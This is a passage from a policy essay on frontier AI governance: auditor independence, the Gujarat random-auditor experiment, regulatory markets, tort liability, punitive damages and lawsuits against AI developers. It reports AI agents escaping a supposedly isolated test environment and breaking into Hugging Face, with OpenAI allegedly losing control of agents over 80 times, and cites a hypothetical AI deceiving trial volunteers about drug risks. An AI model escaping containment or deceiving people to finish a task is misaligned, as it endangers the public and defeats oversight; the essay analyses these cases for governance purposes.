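Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, but even audits at that level were rare when they wrote. They considered one of the first to be a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work.

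Today's audits are therefore much better at catching mistakes than at catching lies. They are still valuable, because a developer can be honest and badly wrong about its own model. But a company that tries to deceive its auditors has a good chance of succeeding, and the public may not realise this. Financial auditors have long had the same problem, which they call the expectations gap. People think a clean audit means there was no fraud, but auditors promise less than that. Printing "AAL-1" on a report might help experts, but a hospital manager may notice only that the model was audited.

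### Who checks the auditors

Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly checked one another. Deloitte reviewed the work of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, and gave the firm a clean report around the end of 2001, weeks after Enron went bankrupt.

Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB. It is a non-profit corporation, but its powers come from law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and budget. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. The board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies.

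Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They think a purely private system would be inadequate, and that governments should also set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence and punish negligent or misleading audits. So these leading supporters of private audits want the law to back them, which fits the weak form of the critics' claim that the softer tools work only with legal backing.

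The PCAOB's record shows the limits of this approach. It judged that 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 lacked enough evidence for at least part of the auditor's opinion. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But the figure is high for a profession that had been under inspection for two decades. Without inspections, though, nobody outside the firms would have known of the problem. An AI overseer could inspect every audit, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

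The industry could also set up its own standards body without waiting for Congress. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026. Such a body could decide which tests every developer should run and who is qualified to run them, so that no developer could lower the standard for itself alone. But if the developers fund it and can leave whenever they like, it will struggle to discipline them. The nuclear industry's own inspectors had the same difficulty at Peach Bottom until the public regulator stepped in.

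### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes giving private firms more power than auditors have. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the system would regulate. They first circulated the idea in 2019. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, argued for a market in AI testing companies.

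The case for independent audits begins with two problems. Legislatures and agencies lack the technical skill to turn their aims into detailed requirements for AI. Governments therefore hand the work to unelected industry standards bodies, even though many of the choices, such as whether 3 failures in 100 is acceptable, are about values.

In a regulatory market, the government would decide what result it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulator could write rules, inspect the company and penalise violations. It could also invent new methods. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, a private regulator for banks builds its own machine-learning tools and requires the banks to let it sample their transactions automatically. The government would measure the results and could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly.

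The government might require that a model comply with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for attack code from a secret, regularly updated set. One private regulator might achieve this by filtering what goes into the model, and another by checking which customers get access to it. Because the government would look mostly at results, it would need fewer experts in method than the PCAOB, which mostly looks at how auditors did their work.

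An obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark want the government to prevent this by setting rules for competition and checking each regulator against the required outcomes. That should work reasonably well for fraud at a bank, which happens often enough to count. It works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose six developers operate for five years without one. That is 30 company-years with no events. If *r* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one company, the chance of seeing none is

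(1 − r)³⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.095, so a clean record of that length is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk of nearly 10 per cent at each company. To show in the same way that the risk was below 0.1 per cent, the government would need about 3,000 company-years of data, which six developers would take 500 years to produce.

The government would instead have to set targets for things it can measure today, such as how a model responds to requests for help with an attack. Deciding which of these measurements predict a catastrophe would take much of the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark say governments lack. Their proposal seems better suited to frequent, countable harms than to the frontier AI disasters that people worry about most.

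### The company picks and pays the auditor

In most audit systems, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000, and another $27 million from selling it consulting and other services. At the German payments company Wirecard, EY approved the accounts for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

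The earlier condition for when a company complies has a counterpart for auditors. An auditor who cares only about money reports a serious problem when

dV < bS

Here *V* is the value of the client's future business, and *d* is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing it. *b* is the chance that someone exposes a report that hides the problem, and *S* is what the auditor loses if that happens.

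Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor expects $20 million in future fees from a developer, and that a critical report raises the chance of losing them by 30 percentage points. An honest report then has an expected cost of $6 million. If a false report has a 2 per cent chance of being exposed and exposure would cost the auditor $100 million, hiding the problem has an expected cost of only $2 million, so the auditor hides it. This changes if the client cannot choose its auditor, because a critical report no longer puts the fees at risk. Even when the client can choose, an honest report becomes the less expensive option if other experts repeat enough of the auditor's work to raise the chance of exposure above 6 per cent.

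After Enron, Congress limited the consulting services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and gave independent directors the power to hire and fire the auditor. The company still pays the auditor, so a conflict of interest remains. Requiring companies by law to commission audits does not remove it either. New York City, for instance, requires bias audits of some hiring software but lets employers choose the auditor.

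Many AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. They need a company's permission to see anything beyond its public product, and a company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite them back. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, impose a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and an experiment in India has already tested one such method.

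### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private environmental auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's emissions and reports them to the state's pollution control board, which can order the plant to close. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year field experiment with the board and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly put about half of 473 plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

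Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and repeated the measurements. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not where.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

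Many audit reports under the old system were false. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit, which made plants look compliant but not implausibly clean.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new ones. So the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

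The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports put these plants at the greatest risk because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In 2015, the board began assigning auditors at random across the state.

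This is unusually good evidence. Plants were randomly assigned to the new rules, so the rules almost certainly caused the difference, and the researchers measured pollution themselves instead of relying on the auditors' reports. However, the changes were introduced together, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well central payment would work without back-checks, or back-checks without random assignment of auditors.

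### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI audits too. The Gujarati auditors knew how to measure smoke, but many reported false numbers because their clients wanted them to. AI auditors would face the same temptation with much larger contracts at stake. A central pool would be easy to set up, at least on paper. Developers would pay a levy into it, and an overseer would use the money to hire auditors. American accounting already has part of this arrangement. Listed companies pay fees that fund the PCAOB, but they still pay their own auditors directly.

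Back-checks, in which a second team repeats an auditor's measurements, are harder to apply to AI. In a pollution audit, the second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. AI has few measurements like that, but some parts of an audit come close. Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 fixed requests for attack code and reports 5 failures, but a second team sends the same requests to the same version of the model and finds 30. If the true rate is 3 per cent, chance alone would usually give between about 19 and 41 failures. A report of 5 would be very hard to explain innocently, and the overseer would have good reason to investigate the auditor.

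But if the second team writes its own requests, it might find 30 failures because it is better at tricking models, and the first auditor may still have been honest. A back-check also can't easily settle whether a company's safety team has enough influence over its executives, because two competent auditors could interview the same people and disagree. An auditor can also please a client without reporting any false numbers, by agreeing to leave the worst risks out of the audit, so an overseer would have to review the audit's scope as well as its results.

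Random assignment works best with many companies and many auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and measuring smoke takes similar skills at most of them. There are only a few frontier developers, and few organisations understand their models well enough to audit them. Some of those organisations have contracts with the developers, which would rule them out. An overseer might have only two or three candidates to choose from, though even that would stop the developer from choosing its own auditor.

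The largest difference is that Gujarat's audit reports went to an authority that could close the plants, while reports under the White House accord go to a committee of the company's own board. Plants in Gujarat also had to admit the auditor, and the dirtiest ones cleaned up because an honest report could now get them closed. Under the accord, an honest auditor would still tell directors something they need to know, and some directors would act on it. But the Gujarat experiment gives no reason to expect better reports to change a company's behaviour unless a regulator reads them. A developer could also leave a voluntary scheme if it disliked its assigned auditor, so random assignment probably requires a legal duty to accept the auditor. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

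### Who counts as an auditor under the accord

The accord calls for an "independent" auditor but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, does not say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may even have helped to design the safeguards it is judging. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) also notes that the accord names no auditors.

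Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary linked to A-LIGN, another such firm, also asks for rules for auditors. It argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals who do poor work. Both firms have a commercial interest in such rules, but they are right about the gap, which anyone can confirm by reading the two-page accord.

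Their interest matters more when it comes to the remedy. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent reviews of audit quality and, where appropriate, accreditation. If accreditation depended mainly on experience with corporate controls, established firms like Schellman would qualify easily, while a small non-profit that is much better at finding dangerous behaviour in models might not. Desai acknowledges that an audit needs both kinds of expertise. A recent product from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, which sets standards for AI agents and insures them, tries to combine the two. It pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

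The accord's wording permits much less than that. According to Mascellino, it allows an "auditor or evaluator", and Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. An evaluator can do that without verifying anything the company says. A developer could also meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor, which Stan reported, by hiring a firm that already works for it and giving that firm three weeks to test one safeguard on one model.

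## The case for liability after harm, and its limits

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives a company a reason to prevent harm without requiring a regulator to know how. If a developer's model helps someone break into a hospital's records, the developer cannot choose a friendly judge the way it may be able to choose a friendly auditor.

A rule to stop such break-ins would require an official to decide whether developers should filter requests, check who their customers are, retrain their models or delay a release. A developer that expects to pay for the damage makes that choice itself, using its own test records, and changes its methods when attackers change theirs. Liability can also apply to harms that no rule or promise covers.

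Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the fullest case for applying tort law to AI. Tort law lets people sue for injuries outside a contract. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to three authors who wanted tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil answers that frontier developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them and are not paid to bear them, and that liability deals directly with this core problem.

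Damages can be large enough to matter to a developer. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, to settle a suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the writers who sued had two unusual advantages that the hospital would lack. The downloaded files showed whose books Anthropic had taken, and copyright law lets a court award a sum per work without proof of loss.

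### Who knows more about the risk

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell sets out four factors that determine when liability does better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. In most industries, the first and last factors favour liability, and the middle two favour regulation.

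The developer knows more about the attack code than any official does, which is also an argument for voluntary commitments. A less informed regulator could easily demand too little, or too much of the wrong thing.

The advantage is smaller for the worst risks. Intelligence agencies probably know more than a software company about which steps in making a biological weapon most would-be attackers fail at. Nobody knows how likely it is that a future model will escape its developer's control. Liability gives a company a reason to investigate such a risk, but a company that wrongly believes the risk is zero will spend nothing on it, however large the damages would be.

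### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and its developer is worth $20 billion. The expected harm is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

The developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

Paying $500 million for a safeguard that removes the risk would be well worth it for society, but a developer that cares only about money won't do it. It also has no financial reason to limit the damage from a disaster unless it can bring the damage below $20 billion. A safeguard that cut the damage from $100 billion to $30 billion would reduce expected harm by $700 million, but the developer would gain nothing because it would go bankrupt either way.

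Today's largest developers are worth far more than $20 billion, which helps, but investors would sell their shares after a catastrophe, leaving the company with less value to compensate victims. Smaller developers are a bigger problem because they have less to lose. If a start-up worth $1 billion released the same model, its expected loss would be only $10 million.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that this is a serious gap and argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. If so, ordinary damages work best on the smaller part of the expected harm.

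### Harms nobody sues over

A company may also escape a suit. Shavell gives three main reasons: each victim may lose too little to make suing worthwhile, the harm may take years to appear, or nobody may be able to tell who caused it.

AI can produce all of these. If a model helps a fraudster take $200 from each of 50,000 people, the total is $10 million, but hardly any victim would hire a lawyer over $200. The hospital may never learn whether its attacker used a model, or which one. Suits over chatbot conversations are easier to bring because the user's account often contains a record of what the chatbot wrote.

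If victims win compensation for only one harm in ten, the developer pays a tenth of the damage. In the compliance condition, the penalty *F* may be large, but the probability *p* of paying it is small. A court could multiply damages by ten, but it would have to know how many cases never reached it. Class actions and suits by state attorneys general help more, since one plaintiff can act for thousands of people with small losses.

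### What lawsuits cost

Liability saves money because courts and lawyers get involved only after something goes wrong, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. That is a good reason to rely on liability rather than inspections for everyday risks such as household ladders.

This reason is weaker for frontier AI, because there are only a few companies to inspect. Lawsuits are expensive, and cases about how a language model influenced someone will need a lot of expert testimony. American studies have often found that only about half of what the tort system costs reaches victims.

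For AI, the knowledge test mostly favours liability, the tests on payment and escape favour regulation for the largest and least traceable harms, and cost does not settle much. Shavell recommends using both in such cases. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that regulators make mistakes because they know too little, while liability fails because some injurers cannot pay or are never sued. Since the two fail for different reasons, a combination generally does better than either. This makes it hard to defend liability as a replacement for binding rules, but it also counts against relying on binding rules alone.

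### Strict liability

Defenders of liability have several ways to strengthen it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his longer article, names two main shortcomings of current American law: victims generally must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances.

To prove negligence, the hospital has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped. If nobody knows how to make a model refuse every disguised request for attack code, there may be no such precaution, and the developer then pays nothing even though its model did the damage.

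Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities that are subject to strict liability because they are uncommon and remain dangerous even with care. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to invent new safeguards and to consider whether to release the model at all.

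A court might not accept the comparison. Using a chatbot is now very common, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the ruling could depend on which activity the judge considers. Strict liability also would not change the $20 billion limit.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can raise that limit. If the law required the developer to carry $100 billion in cover, an insurer that understood the risk would charge about $1 billion for it. The developer could then save money by buying the $500 million safeguard and showing it to the insurer. In this example, cover of a little over $30 billion would be enough, because the premium plus the developer's own exposure would come to more than $500 million.

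Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), describes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model can find new software flaws would need far more cover than one whose model can only draft letters.

Insurers would struggle to price this risk because they set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe. An insurer that estimated the risk at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would charge $100 million, and the developer would again refuse the safeguard. Cover on this scale may not exist. After more than sixty years, the American nuclear industry has a combined compensation pool of about $16 billion. An insurer can also go bankrupt, so requiring developers to insure against $100 billion in harm does not guarantee that the money would be paid.

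### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's most original proposal is to make companies pay for risking catastrophes, even ones that have not happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it lies to people about the drug's risks, and some of them fall ill. A court can award them compensation. But the incident also shows that the company released a system that would deceive people to finish a task, which could have done far more harm in another setting. Weil would let the court add punitive damages for that larger risk.

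The arithmetic can be worked out for the $20 billion developer. It could not pay $80 billion of the damage in a catastrophe, so its uncovered expected harm is 0.01 × $80 billion, or $800 million. Suppose the model also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a near miss that does $50 million in damage. The right punitive award is then

$800 million ÷ 0.10 = $8 billion

The developer now expects to lose $805 million from near misses and $200 million from a catastrophe. The $1.005 billion total matches the harm it expects to cause others and makes the $500 million safeguard worth buying.

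This only works if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of one were below 4 per cent, the award would have to exceed $20 billion, and the developer could not pay that either. The court would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, which nobody knows. An award of $8 billion would be 160 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, although it has also let courts consider harm that nearly happened.

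Weil also concedes that liability could give companies strong incentives to prevent near misses, or "warning shots", while doing little about the larger danger. Suppose a $50 million patch prevents the near misses but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. It saves the developer $805 million, for a net gain of $755 million. The full safeguard saves $1.005 billion but costs $500 million, for a net gain of $505 million, so the developer buys the patch.

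Weil would therefore allow these damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This limit removes the bad incentive, but in this example the court would award nothing extra, and the developer's expected loss from a catastrophe would again be $200 million. The proposal is strongest where the same flaw causes both small and large harms, as deception might. A court would need good technical evidence to know when that is true.

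### The suits over suicides

No court has tried Weil's scheme, but plaintiffs are testing ordinary liability on several kinds of AI harm.

| Case | Harm | Filed | What the plaintiff must mainly prove | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Death in February 2024 | October 2024 | A defective product or careless conduct that caused the death | Settled in January 2026 |
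| Raine v. OpenAI | Death in April 2025 | August 2025 | The same | Pending |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Alleged deception and harm to users over several years | 14 October 2026 | Misleading claims about safety | Pending |
| California v. OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 | 16 November 2026 | Misleading claims, and a public nuisance | Pending |

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) examines this theory. If a court accepts it, his parents will not have to show that OpenAI was careless, but they will still have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial cause of his death. OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help more than 100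 times and that he broke its terms of use.

*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists four in which families make another argument, based on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If a company broke a criminal law meant to protect people like the victim, a court can presume that it was negligent. But it is hard to apply the word "deliberately" to a chatbot's output.

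Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the first twelve product liability cases against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared questions, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

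A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause it because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI is liable.

The case that has gone furthest is Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. She sued after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Character Technologies and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

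Companies changed their products before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued, and Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. These changes are some of the best evidence that liability affects AI companies, although newspapers and legislators were pressing them at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate. The evidence also comes from harms with a known victim and a saved conversation, where Shavell's tests favour liability most.

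### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

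California's account is much more critical. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing and missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

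California is using two laws that are not specific to AI. One prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the whole public shares. Factory smoke is the traditional example. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet.

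An important advantage of nuisance law here is that the state can ask the judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models before a worse attack happens. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. That would be closer to Weil's near-miss damages than making OpenAI pay for Hugging Face's repairs, but the amount would depend on what OpenAI earned rather than on how bad a catastrophe might have been.

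American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. Local governments in California used it against makers of lead paint and eventually won a $305 million settlement, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance award against an opioid maker in 2021. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company did not interfere with a public right. It has already complained that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and it points to the technical reports it has published since the attack.

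A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose information it would rather keep private. The state had already sent OpenAI subpoenas, or legal demands for information, but the California Attorney General says they produced little beyond public material and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a judge can decide what OpenAI must hand over, whereas an invited auditor who finds a file missing can only complain or leave.

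### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may still be liable for deception if it misleads people about what it is doing. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. State laws use similar tests, and a state can often win without proving that any particular customer lost money.

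Suppose a developer announces in January that it will test every model for attack code. If it intends to keep that promise but drops the tests in June because they are too expensive, the promise was probably not deceptive. But if its website still advertises the tests in July, that statement is false. The January promise would also be deceptive if the developer never intended to keep it.

Facebook's case shows how this can turn a promise into an enforceable duty. The company told users they could keep their information private, then repeatedly shared it. The commission charged Facebook with deception in 2011, and Facebook settled without a fine by accepting a legal order about its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

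Eight states are suing OpenAI, mainly over alleged deception. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as part of a false appearance of safety.

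The pledge is probably one of the weaker parts of the states' case. They would have to show that it misled consumers about something that mattered to them, and few parents choose a homework app based on how its maker allocates computing power. Claims that the app suits children of a certain age are much easier to connect to a parent's decision. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep improving them.

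The penalties could be large because states can often count each violation separately. Florida, which sued in June 2026, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. Courts often award far less than the maximum, but states have recently won large sums from technology companies. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before the eight states sued, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

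Besides money, some of the states want courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court agreed, a county judge would have to do the work of a frontier AI regulator without a regulator's staff.

Deception law has the side effect of discouraging specific safety promises. A state could disprove a developer's promise that "fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for attack code will succeed", but not a promise to "take security seriously", so a cautious lawyer will recommend the vaguer promise or none at all.

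States can avoid this by getting a specific promise in a binding agreement, as California did in 2025 when it approved OpenAI's restructuring plan. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, says the agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model. California could bargain for those terms because OpenAI needed its approval, whereas a company making an ordinary safety pledge needs no such approval.

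### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union planned two laws on liability for AI but dropped one, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in September 2022. The directive would have helped people who had to prove that someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

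The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, so a case like the Raines' could be covered.

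The directive also deals with opacity. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. That would help claimants when even the developer cannot fully explain its model.

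In most cases, a maker still escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a lot for AI, because a developer might use it for a dangerous behaviour that no known test would have found. Member states may restrict the defence.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital in the running example could not use it. A patient injured when the attack shut down the hospital's equipment could claim compensation if a court found the model defective. The hospital would usually have to prove fault under national law, which the AI Liability Directive would have made easier.

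## The case for enforceable rules

Companies decide what their voluntary commitments and invited audits cover, and a lawsuit usually starts after someone gets hurt. Supporters of enforceable rules want a public authority to set a duty for every developer before that happens.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, argues in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself" and that democratic institutions should write AI's rules. He does not object to industry standards as such. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body led by the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society take part and someone enforces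 the result. It argues that if compliance is voluntary, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

The essay's two models come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force cannot pass laws, but it can blacklist a country, and banks elsewhere then treat business with that country as risky. After the 2008 financial crisis, an international committee of bank supervisors agreed on the Basel III rules, which set how much capital banks must hold. National regulators enforce them. In both cases, standards with no legal force of their own work because others can impose consequences on those who ignore them. This supports the weak form of the critics' claim, that soft law needs the backing of law or something like it.

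Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, bases her case for enforceable rules on social media. She called self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" in an interview reported in IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026). Her main example is Meta, which she says concealed evidence that its products harmed children. Khan wants Congress to legislate, but she doesn't want enforcers to wait for it. She thinks that product liability, consumer protection and nuisance law already apply to AI, and that investigators should find out what executives knew about dangerous behaviour by their models.

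Proposals for binding rules differ on who should write them. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate in September 2026 for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) instead proposes letting the industry write binding rules under government oversight, as parts of the American financial industry do. Both proposals would stop companies from opting out.

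### Why half measures can make things worse

Hartzog and colleagues argue that audits, ethics codes and transparency can do harm by persuading the public and lawmakers that someone has dealt with the problem while the harmful practice continues.

Transparency has limits. If the developer in the running example publishes its finding that the model writes working attack code in 3 attempts out of 100, the hospital learns about the danger but has no power to make the developer fix it. Hartzog and colleagues draw on a list of such limits by the researchers Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford. A company can also hide a damaging fact among thousands of harmless ones, and each customer has to find the information, understand it and compare it with what rival companies publish.

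Technical improvement has a different weakness, which is that it can also make harmful uses more effective. An auditor might confirm that a facial recognition system works equally well on people of every race. Police looking for a kidnapper are better off with that system than with a biased one, but they can also use it to track people who attend a protest more reliably. Hartzog and colleagues argue that accurate systems can be more dangerous, and that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist.

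Hartzog and colleagues are hardest on self-imposed ethics codes, which they call ineffective. Companies readily renounce practices that were never part of their business but say little about the dubious ones that make money. Hartzog and colleagues see more use in transparency and bias reduction, which they call "foundational and stackable", meaning that law can build on them. Their proposed remedies include duties of loyalty and care towards users, rules on design, outright bans on the most dangerous uses, and a right for individuals to sue.

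Most of their evidence comes from about thirty years of American privacy policy, which they consider a spectacular failure. The same evidence suggests that legal force alone is not enough, since the law requires many privacy notices and consent boxes. Facebook's 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission was also binding and required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme effective for a period that ended in early 2017, although the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then obtained data on tens of millions of users. An enforceable rule can therefore also be a half measure if it only requires procedures and lets the company decide what they should achieve.

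### The argument from competition

A developer whose leaders want to be careful may not be able to afford it alone. Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market that earns them $200 million a year in profit. These figures are all invented:

- Being careful costs a company $20 million a year in testing and delay.
- If one company rushes while the other is careful, the company that rushes takes $50 million in profit from its rival.
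- Each company that rushes makes an accident more likely. This costs both companies an expected $40 million, because an accident would lead to lost trust and tighter regulation for everyone.

The table shows yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
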